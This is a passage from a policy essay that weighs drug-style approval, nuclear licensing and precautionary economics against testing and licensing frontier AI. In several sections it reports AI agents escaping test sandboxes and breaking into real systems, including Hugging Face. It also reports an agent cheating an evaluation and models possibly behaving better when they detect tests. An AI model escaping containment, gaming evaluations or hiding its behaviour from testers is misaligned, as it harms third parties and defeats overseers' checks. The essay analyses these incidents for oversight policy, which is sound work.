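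Other critics think the FDA is too lenient. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, notes that many drugs are approved based on insufficient studies, and asks whether an obsession with innovation is undermining innovation. Ramachandran (2025) told a Senate committee that the agency's more significant role is to shape what companies invent. If a company has to show that a drug works, it has a reason to look for drugs that do. Counting only the drugs lost to slow approval leaves out this incentive, just as counting only delayed AI models would leave out any safety research that testing encouraged.

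### What Operation Warp Speed did not skip

Klein and Thompson's favourite example of fast government is also a drug approval, that of the Covid vaccines in 2020. *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, finds that the accelerated approval had unprecedented net benefits. Pfizer's trial enrolled about 44,000 people, and the FDA wanted at least two months of safety data on half of them. Pfizer applied on 20 November 2020 and received authorisation three weeks later.

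Most of the time saved came from doing steps in parallel. Companies overlapped stages of their trials and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, because the government had agreed to pay for the doses. Pfizer took no research money from Warp Speed, but it had an advance order for 100 million doses. If the trials had failed, the government and the companies would have lost money, but nobody would have received a vaccine that didn't work.

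An AI regulator could do something similar by starting its tests on a nearly finished model while the company prepares for release. It would have to repeat some tests on the final version, since late training can change how a model behaves. Warp Speed therefore supports fast testing but gives little reason to skip it.

### How companies and governments test AI now

The federal order that followed Hassett's remark was much weaker than drug approval. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model before release. The National Security Agency designs a classified test of hacking ability, and the government can have the model for up to 30 days, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified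 Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* says the classified process also determines which models the framework covers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed institute in the Commerce Department, already tested models under voluntary agreements. It focuses on cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before release but has no legal power to block a release. If either institute finds something alarming, it can tell the company, which decides what to do.

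Companies run many more tests themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published a 244-page system card describing its tests. *Overview*, a summary of the card, reports that the model succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts in a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had succeeded in 15.2 per cent. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's own test, a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, according to corsummit.netlify.app.

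Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published such a card for a model it wasn't selling. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June, less than three months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Another version, Claude Mythos 5, has some of those safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

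With Mythos Preview, testing changed the release without stopping it for long. Defenders got a head start, and the public got most of the model's abilities within a few months. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's simulation three weeks later, so one company's restraint may not give defenders much time.

The restraint was also voluntary, since Anthropic's own scaling policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models, did not require it to hold Mythos Preview back. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts an argument about this between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI safety laws. Amodei listed the delay among the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety. Calvin complained that the latest version of the policy had dropped the commitment to slow down or stop if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended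 the change as necessary flexibility. Both descriptions can be accurate, and together they support deciding in advance what happens after a bad result.

### How much a good result proves

Hacking ability is fairly easy to test, because an attack either works or doesn't. It is much harder to show that a model will not act against its developers' wishes when it has the chance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes that case for the company's own models by arguing that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known misbehaviour is unlikely to do great harm, and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from any misalignment the company has missed. Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour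 in tests weaker evidence.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not redact any of it.

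Drug regulators would not accept this kind of assurance for long. A finding that a model is safe because it can't yet do much has to be made again for each stronger model, and the tests are getting worse at showing how strong a model is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities needed for AI research are becoming harder to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of those abilities have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to tell strong models apart.

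METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's evidence on whether AI could dangerously speed up research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a small survey of how staff used the model, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR relied instead on later evidence, including its own evaluations. In November, with much more access, METR again accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

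Outsiders can check little of that reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. Drug companies keep secrets too, but the FDA sees their trial data and knows roughly what to look for. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

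### When a six-week test is worth the delay

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the test. Suppose a test delays every frontier model by six weeks, and each week costs developers and users $100 million. The test then costs $600 million per model. Suppose also that 1 per cent of models would cause $200 billion of harm if nobody caught the problem. The expected harm from each model is $2 billion. A test that catches half of the dangerous models saves:

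$$0.5 \times 0.01 \times \$200\ \text{billion} = \$1\ \text{billion}$$

That is $400 million more than the delay costs. A test that catches only a fifth of them saves $400 million, which is $200 million less than it costs. The test breaks even if it catches 30 per cent:

$$\frac{\$600\ \text{million}}{\$2\ \text{billion}} = 0.3$$

A shorter test can afford to be worse:

| Delay | Cost per model | Share of dangerous models the test must catch |
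|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $200 million | 10 per cent |
| 30 days | About $430 million | About 21 per cent |
| 6 weeks | $600 million | 30 per cent |
| 6 months | $2.6 billion | Even a perfect test would not pay |

The numbers are invented, and other plausible ones would lead to different answers. For example, if the harm were $20 billion, even a perfect six-week test would save only $200 million. This kind of calculation also can't account for extinction.

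The calculation also overstates the test's value in three ways. First, a dangerous model should count as caught only if the harm is prevented. If a test detects half of the dangerous models but companies act on only half of those warnings, it saves $500 million, which no longer justifies its cost. Second, companies' own tests would have caught some dangerous models anyway. If they would have caught 30 per cent, an official test that brings the total to 50 per cent adds only 20 percentage points. Third, some harmless models will fail the test. If 5 per cent of them do, and each waits another ten weeks while the company disproves the result, the average cost rises by about $50 million.

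Nobody knows what share of dangerous models today's tests would catch. For hacking it may well be above 30 per cent, since tests of Mythos Preview revealed a danger that the company then acted on. For hidden misalignment, METR's doubts suggest it could be far lower. A fixed six-week wait for every kind of risk would be hard to justify on these figures, but a short test for hacking and biological weapons looks well worth its cost. Better tests for misalignment would be very valuable, because each extra tenth of the dangerous models they caught would save $200 million per release.

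### Where models differ from medicines

A patient who takes an experimental drug mostly accepts a risk to their own health, and Tabarrok's case against slow drug approval is most persuasive for someone who is dying and willing to try anything. People whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack never agreed to that risk, so the argument that the state should let people choose their own risks doesn't apply. They may also lose something if a useful model arrives late, so their lack of consent doesn't settle how long a test should take.

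Clinical trials also have endpoints, the results that the company and the regulator agree in advance to measure, such as whether patients live longer. Some endpoints are disputed. For many cancer drugs, for example, the FDA accepts a sign such as a shrinking tumour, which may not mean a longer life. But survival is clearly defined and can be counted, and AI tests have no comparable measure for loss of control. An AI model, unlike a drug, can also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in tests because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

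Delay also matters more for AI than for drugs. A medicine can stay in use for decades, so a year's delay takes up a small part of its useful life. If a developer replaces its best model every six months, a six-week delay takes up nearly a quarter of that period. A drug stays the same molecule after approval, whereas a developer can change a model's safeguards, give it new tools or train it further. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same model underneath, but testing one would provide little evidence of how safe it is to release the other.

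People can also turn to untested alternatives during a delay. *Peltzman Revisited* argues that studies of the FDA should count the untested treatments people use while they wait for an approved one. Similarly, a company waiting for an AI model to be released might switch to a downloadable foreign model that no American agency has examined, which would make the delay more harmful and the testing less effective.

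The difference between drugs and AI that most weakens the case for an FDA for AI is that a model can cause harm before anyone releases it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured it. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 records, but did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It later searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that such systems will always behave as intended.

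A rule that begins at release would not have prevented these incidents. Drug law addresses the same problem with an earlier check. Before a company first gives a new drug to human volunteers, it must send its plan to the FDA and wait 30 days. The trial can then begin unless the agency objects. An AI version could require a developer to show that its test environment is secure before it gives a powerful model hacking tools.

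### Drug reforms that would suit AI

That 30-day rule is also a good model for a deadline, because silence counts as permission. The FDA worked this way for new drugs before 1962, and an AI regulator could too. An overworked agency may object just to gain time, so the law should require it to name the danger it has found and the result that would satisfy it. The FDA's experience suggests that more funding also helps. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* reports that after the agency began charging companies fees in the 1990s to pay for more reviewers, approvals became faster and the rate of later drug withdrawals did not rise.

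Staged approval would suit AI even better. Under the FDA's accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug on early evidence if it promises to complete further studies. Manhattan Institute's *Slow, Costly Clinical Trials Drag Down Biomedical Breakthroughs* cites a review in which drugs for diseases other than cancer reached patients about four and a half years sooner this way. Three-quarters of them would eventually win regular approval. Cancer drugs, which make up 60 per cent of accelerated approvals according to the Petrie-Flom Center, have done worse, because companies only occasionally carry out the promised studies.

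Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a few defenders and then released a public model with safeguards, which was a staged approval without a regulator. A law could require these stages for models that show dangerous abilities, and let permission for each stage lapse if the company doesn't report what happened in it. Checks after release would also find failures that no earlier test could. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that one of the filters meant to block dangerous chemical and biological requests had a gap that it hadn't noticed for eleven months.

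Tabarrok's blog, Marginal Revolution, has long argued that countries should recognise each other's drug approvals. It praises a British procedure that promises approval within 67 days for drugs the European Union has already approved, and a proposal in New Zealand to speed up decisions on medicines that two trusted foreign regulators have accepted. The AI institutes don't approve models, but they could accept each other's test results. A developer would then go through one test of biological risks instead of separate tests in Washington, London and Brussels. If that test missed a danger, every country would miss it, so the institutes would do better to divide the subjects between them and occasionally repeat each other's work. America's hacking test is harder to share because it is classified.

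## Do irreversible and catastrophic risks justify treating frontier AI differently?

The vetocracy critique assumes that approving a project by mistake does limited damage. That is true of an ugly apartment building, which its owner can knock down, but not of a mistake that causes human extinction. This is the main argument for treating frontier AI as an exception, and someone can accept it while agreeing with everything abundance writers say about housing. But people have also used fear of disaster to justify some very expensive regulation, above all of nuclear power. The case for an exception therefore depends on how large the risk is and whether a delay would reduce it.

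### Weak and strong precaution

The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak precautionary principle. Governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but they can still decide that a measure costs too much. San Francisco has adopted a similar principle, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008).

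The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Sachs (2011) defends it in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, partly because it makes companies research the dangers of their products. An AI licensing law would normally follow the strong version, while a disclosure law such as SB 53 needs only the weak one.

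Sunstein (2003) objected that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulating is risky too. If the principle required developers to prove their models safe, it would also require supporters of that rule to prove that no patient would die for lack of an AI-designed drug. They couldn't, so the principle would forbid the rule as well as the model. This is a good objection to a general duty to avoid all risks, but a legislature doesn't need one. It can put the burden of proof on developers for one danger, because they know most about it, and accept the drawbacks.

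Sunstein prefers two narrower principles, which he sets out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defends the second principle partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate how much even a small chance of a truly catastrophic loss matters. He also thinks politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Unlike FDA reviewers, who are tempted to be too careful, a legislator considering a disaster that has never happened is tempted not to be careful enough.

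"Irreversible" can mean several things, however. Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. If an Alaskan oil project is delayed for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. He therefore gives the word two more useful meanings. A harm can be irreversible because it takes away future choices, or because it destroys something distinctive and irreplaceable, such as a species. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses. A late software release usually isn't irreversible, but the death of a patient whom faster AI development could have saved is. Both sides can therefore point to permanent losses, and those losses have to be compared.

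### The value of waiting to learn

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in 1974 why irreversibility should make people more cautious. They considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much it is worth undeveloped. If people will learn more later, developing now destroys their chance to use that knowledge. Economists call the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value, and it matters even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

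The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own computers. Suppose the model would bring $10 billion of benefits a year for two years. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case it would also do $40 billion of harm a year. Publishing now has an expected value of:

$$2 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 2 \times 40 = \$4\ \text{billion}$$

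That looks worthwhile. But suppose the company could find out within a year whether the model is dangerous. If it waited and then published only a safe model, it would lose the first year's benefits and still do better:

$$0.8 \times 10 = \$8\ \text{billion}$$

Now suppose the company keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers. It can release the model today and withdraw it after a year if it proves dangerous, which is worth $10 billion:

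$$10 - 0.2 \times 40 + 0.8 \times 10 = \$10\ \text{billion}$$

On these figures, a delay makes sense for a downloadable model but not for one the company can withdraw. Even for a downloadable model, it makes sense only if someone learns something during the delay. If the company knew no more after a year, it would face the same gamble with only one year of benefits left, worth $2 billion, and should have published at the start. A waiting period without a research programme is hard to defend on these grounds.

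People can discover some facts about a model only by using it, so delaying its release can also prevent learning. A limited release, like that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, is one way to avoid this problem.

### Jones's model of growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his simpler model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g*, say 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a chance *δ* of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as:

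$$v(c) \le \frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so *v(c)* is roughly 6. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 10 and people should use the AI. At 2 per cent, it is 5 and they should stop at once.

As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable to them, so at some point they should stop running the AI even at the lower risk. That point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with *γ* (gamma). If *γ* is 1, extra consumption loses value slowly enough that people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent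 richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble. Without it, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking:

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10 per cent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 per cent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
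| *γ* = 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones's main result is in the bottom two rows. If wellbeing has a ceiling, as it does in this model when *γ* is above 1, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but longer lives justify a much larger one. He explains that lives saved from disease and lives lost to extinction are measured in the same units, whereas people value extra money less the more they have. He finds the top row's tolerance of risk unappealing.

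So the abundance case for AI is stronger when it is about medicine than when it is about income. But a cutoff of 29 per cent doesn't mean that a government should allow a 29 per cent risk, because the model only compares using AI with never using it. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall. If a year of safety research would halve the risk, it would be reckless to skip it just because taking the original risk was better than giving up AI forever. Jones also counts a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people would disagree.

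### What half a year's delay has to achieve

Most proposals for testing and licensing would delay AI, so the more useful calculation is how much a delay has to reduce the risk. Suppose a half-year delay means going without benefits worth 2 per cent of annual consumption. It costs 1 per cent of one year's consumption. If survival is worth 30 years' consumption, the delay pays for itself when it lowers the chance of extinction by:

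$$\frac{0.01}{30} \approx 0.00033$$

That is 0.033 percentage points, or one chance in 3,000. Thirty years' consumption is a low value for a life. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones uses the $10 million that American regulators typically assign to a life, which is about 180 times annual consumption per person. At that value, one chance in 18,000 is enough. Neither figure includes future generations.

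Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Even if the true risk is only 1 per cent, a half-year delay would need to remove only a thirtieth of it to be justified. Whether it would do so depends on the quality of the tests and research done during the delay.

The result is very sensitive to what AI would otherwise have delivered:

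| What arrives half a year late | Required fall in extinction risk if survival is worth 30 years' consumption | If it is worth 180 years' |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits worth 2 per cent of annual consumption | 0.033 points | 0.006 points |
| Benefits worth 10 per cent of annual consumption | 0.17 points | 0.03 points |
| A rise in growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year | 4 points | 0.7 points |
| A fall in the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |

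The third row is so high because starting faster growth later leaves everyone about 4 per cent poorer in each later year, which adds up to 1.2 years' consumption over 30 years. That figure somewhat overstates the loss, since those people would already be rich. The last row compares deaths with deaths, so it doesn't depend on the value of survival. It is also too high, since most people who die during the delay would be old and have fewer years to lose. Still, someone who expects AI to cure most diseases soon, rather than modestly raise office productivity, has a serious reason to oppose long delays.

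A rival can change whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a delay by American companies cuts the risk from their own models by 0.1 points, but might let a less careful rival take the lead, which would add 1 point. If the chance of that is one in five, the delay raises the total risk by 0.1 points and is a mistake even if it costs nothing. On the assumptions in the first row, with survival worth 30 years' consumption, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of the rival taking the lead is below about one in fifteen. People who want a slower pace often discuss China because an agreement that binds both sides would remove most of this problem.

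Governments can also reduce the risk by funding safety research. Jones calculates that Americans would rationally pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. He finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, even after allowing for how little it might achieve. The exceptions are scenarios where the risk is low and the research hardly works. This should appeal to abundance writers, because paying for safety research doesn't require anyone to wait.

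### The Hugging Face break-in

The numbers above are largely guesses because AI has never caused a global catastrophe. The most relevant recent event is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and both companies patched the flaws the agents had used.

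Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, wrote about the incident in Persuasion a day after it became news. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* points out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against this kind of behaviour and told the system to pursue advanced attacks. Once free, the system finished its task and reported the results. Kaplan concludes that computers have no goals beyond their instructions, so there is no "them" to fear.

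Other details in Kaplan's article are less reassuring. The system reasoned that Hugging Face's security programs might help with its task, and it used flaws in both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems to cheat the evaluation. That fits Kaplan's view that it had no wish to conquer anything. But OpenAI didn't want it to cheat, and learned of the escape from Hugging Face. An AI system with no desires of its own can still do serious damage if it pursues an assigned goal in ways nobody expected.

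The incident shows that a leading company can lose control of its agents before releasing them, which undermines the assumption that it can always withdraw a model it runs on its own computers. It doesn't show that such agents could kill everyone or would resist attempts to stop them. After July, it is reasonable to trust AI companies' containment somewhat less and to worry only a little more about extinction.

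Better evidence may be hard to get. Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes" about the danger from superintelligence. If people can already describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. And anyone who worked out a detailed route would be wise not to publish it. He is right that it is unfair to demand a complete scenario, but someone raising a false alarm could cite the same paradoxes. Failures of containment are useful evidence because researchers can observe them without waiting for a catastrophe.

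Nielsen also has an answer to Kaplan's point that a person who orders an AI to wipe out humanity is the one to blame. Blaming the user would be correct, but it would not help the victims. Nielsen argues that the power the system gives people matters most, whoever is in charge of it. He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He expects people to discover some eventually, and AI to speed that up.

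Kaplan is more persuasive about the risks of not building AI. An AI that can design a virus can also help design a vaccine, and AI might help with asteroids, climate change or failing food supplies. He says that road accidents kill over a million people a year and that self-driving vehicles could reduce the toll by 80 to 90 per cent. If delaying frontier AI postponed that whole benefit by half a year, at least 400,000 more people would die. That would be terrible, but a fall of 0.005 percentage points in the chance of losing 8 billion people would offset it. In any case, a well-written rule for frontier AI needn't cover self-driving cars.

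Kaplan also argues that self-improvement always runs into a limit, just as a web browser can't load a page before the user asks for it. This is true, but the limit for AI research could still be far above human ability. Despite his scepticism, he wants independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve at least the more powerful" systems, with procedures that keep costs low. He rejects a ban on superintelligence, but the approval he supports would be stricter than any American law now in force. The case for testing therefore doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction.

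### Resilience instead of restriction

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson with a stronger case against restrictions, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a measure needs more justification if it acts before harm has occurred, restricts companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers, and more still if it does several of these.

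They compare AI with nuclear weapons. Treaties, inspections and even military force have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, and this was feasible partly because the weapons need enriched uranium. They see no such physical bottleneck in AI. The main techniques are public, and they expect rivals to match the best models within months. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to restrict downloadable models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Each new technology could require similar restrictions.

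They prefer resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm and recover from it, and propose measures that don't require an AI company to wait. When early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, the lasting defence came from better software, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human can match have been free for years, and defenders have benefited most from them. For biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

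This is convincing for most crime and for many cyberattacks. It is less convincing for extinction, because recovery requires survivors. Even for ordinary attacks, a delay can give schools and hospitals the time they need to fix their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They object mainly to treating restriction as a lasting solution. A few months' delay helps much more if a government uses the time to pay for repairs.

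They also use the vetocracy critique to explain why governments have neglected resilience. Building resilience requires cooperation among many agencies, legislators and local bodies, and decades of "accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism" have weakened the American government's ability to achieve it. An order that restricts a handful of companies looks attractive because a president can issue it alone. On this account, vetocracy makes harsh AI rules more likely, so people who dislike those rules have a good reason to make the rest of government work faster.

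*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of its premises, including its labeling of some dangers as "speculative" and then giving them low priority. That criticism is fair where the danger is irreversible, because it may be too late to act by the time the danger is no longer speculative.

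### Carlsmith on building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith (2026) gives a simple argument for slowing down in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that making each new generation of AI safe takes time, and that if people don't have enough time, they fail to make it safe. Someone who admits that this could happen, but rules out ever slowing down, has no plan for surviving it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself.

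His main recommendation is to "build the brakes", so that governments can slow AI down if the evidence becomes more worrying. This is Sunstein's option in practice. A country could prepare the inspections and legal powers now and might never use them. Preparing them would have much smaller downsides than an immediate pause, though the powers could be abused.

He disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about the bottleneck. Frontier AI needs huge amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something physical to control. But he concedes that this control would weaken. Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip, and their ideas are much harder to monitor than a data centre, so any hardware that escaped the rules would become more dangerous every year.

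Carlsmith takes the costs of restraint as seriously as most of its opponents do. International control could concentrate power in whoever runs it, or let authoritarian governments gain ground. A clumsy attempt could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. A pause could also create an "overhang", in which progress accumulates and then reaches an unprepared society all at once. He notes that stopping everybody is simpler than deciding when to let them continue, because approving further work may require inspectors to see companies' secrets. Anyone who supports a pause should therefore explain how it would end.

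### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the hardest case for anyone who wants to license AI because of a small chance of disaster. American law has required a federal licence for civilian reactors since 1954 because a meltdown can contaminate a whole region. Abundance writers regard the resulting licensing system as ruinous.

For decades, a utility needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, so opponents could contest the operating permit after the utility had spent most of the money. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, federal regulators required evacuation plans. The county around the Shoreham plant on Long Island refused to take part in one, and the plant, which cost about $6 billion, never operated commercially. Regulators also expect operators to keep radiation doses as low as is reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit, so there is no clear point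 at which to stop adding precautions. Meanwhile, utilities burned coal, whose smoke has killed far more people than reactors have.

Licensing doesn't explain all of this. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt American reactors in the 1970s and 1980s. France licensed its reactors too, and built most of its fleet in about fifteen years with a few standard designs. South Korea builds licensed reactors for far less than the United States does. American licensing was unusually bad because rules changed during construction and so many outsiders could intervene.

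AI licensing is easier to justify than nuclear licensing, and cheaper. The worst reactor accident would be a regional disaster, while some AI researchers fear an AI disaster that would kill everyone. A reactor also can't copy itself or leave its site. And a half-built reactor earns nothing while interest accumulates, sometimes for a decade, but an AI developer waiting a month for a test can keep selling its previous model.

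Other differences between nuclear reactors and frontier AI count against licensing them the same way. Nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor might fail, but nobody can do the same for a frontier model, so an AI regulator would have less basis for approving one. AI also changes much faster. In 2025, President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months. That was a big improvement for reactors, but an 18-month review would make no sense for a model that its developer replaces after six months.

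Nuclear power may show that catastrophic risk justifies starting to regulate but gives regulators no reason to ever stop. In Arrow and Fisher's argument, waiting is valuable because people may learn that the danger was smaller than they feared, but they get that value only if they then relax the rules. Nuclear regulators largely neglected this second part. An AI licensing law should specify in advance which results would loosen its requirements, and it should expire if nobody can show that it is still needed.

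### Buterin on bulldozers and defence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a political scale from "bulldozer" to "vetocracy" in a 2021 essay. At the bulldozer end, one actor can do something large and disruptive without asking permission. He thought a person could choose different places on the scale for different issues. One of the positions he described was that the physical world has too much vetocracy and the digital world too many bulldozers. Someone who holds it can support both apartments and AI testing without contradiction, though the one-dial theory predicts that the combination won't last politically.

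In 2023 Buterin suggested treating technologies differently depending on their type. He broadly favours progress but wants to speed up inventions that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filtering, vaccines and secure software. He calls this "d/acc", for defensive acceleration. It fits with Kapoor and Narayanan's resilience approach. It also gives abundance writers projects to support, since better ventilation needs building work and new vaccines need trials, and both could benefit from fewer obstacles.

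Frontier AI is difficult to classify this way because the same model can help both attackers and defenders. Timing may also favour the attacker. A virus spreads by itself, but even if AI designs a vaccine in a day, people still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade billions of others to take it.

Buterin seems to have recognised that defence might not be enough. In January 2025 he described an emergency measure that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, though he wanted to try legal liability first. Large AI chips would need signatures every week from three international bodies, and would stop working if any one refused. Each body would hold a very powerful veto, but it would apply to every large AI chip at once, so no body could use it to favour one company over another. A body could still refuse over an unrelated matter, such as a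 trade dispute, and stop medical research along with all other work that relies on these chips.

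## Can government become capable enough to oversee frontier AI?

An official who can refuse a licence or switch off chips also has to know when to do it. Abundance writers want government to have that kind of competence. They would replace many weak checks with one authority that has the staff and the legal right to decide, like the German one Fukuyama admired. Teles told Lindsey that everyone in the movement agrees on the need for more state capacity. He said that even people on the far left who want the central planning of 1950s France realise that the National Environmental Policy Act would stop their planners too.

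### Pahlka on rules, hiring and procurement

Jennifer Pahlka has written extensively about why agencies fail to do what their own leaders want. The AI Policy Podcast's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government for the AI Era* (2026) traces her career from filing paperwork at a child welfare agency to helping start the US Digital Service, a team of technologists in the Obama administration.

Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, describes how a sensible rule becomes rigid as it passes down through an agency. A federal law on computer security offers about 300 controls, from which each team should choose the ones that suit its software. In practice, teams routinely have to implement all 300, which can add months or even years to a project. Managers at several levels must approve the launch, but few of them know the software well enough to judge which controls matter, and compliance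 officers have a strong incentive to insist on the full list. Pahlka calls the process a vetocracy because any one person involved can stop the agency from accepting a risk.

Hiring has similar problems. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers in a Pentagon contest to find flaws in its software, and the team that ran it encouraged him to apply for a job. A personnel officer saw no connection between the programming tools on his CV and the job description, and rejected him at the first screening. When the team intervened, Cable was advised to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and then reapply. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials stepped in. Many agencies let only personnel staff judge applications because they wrongly think the law requires it. A pilot in which experts assessed the applicants produced better hires.

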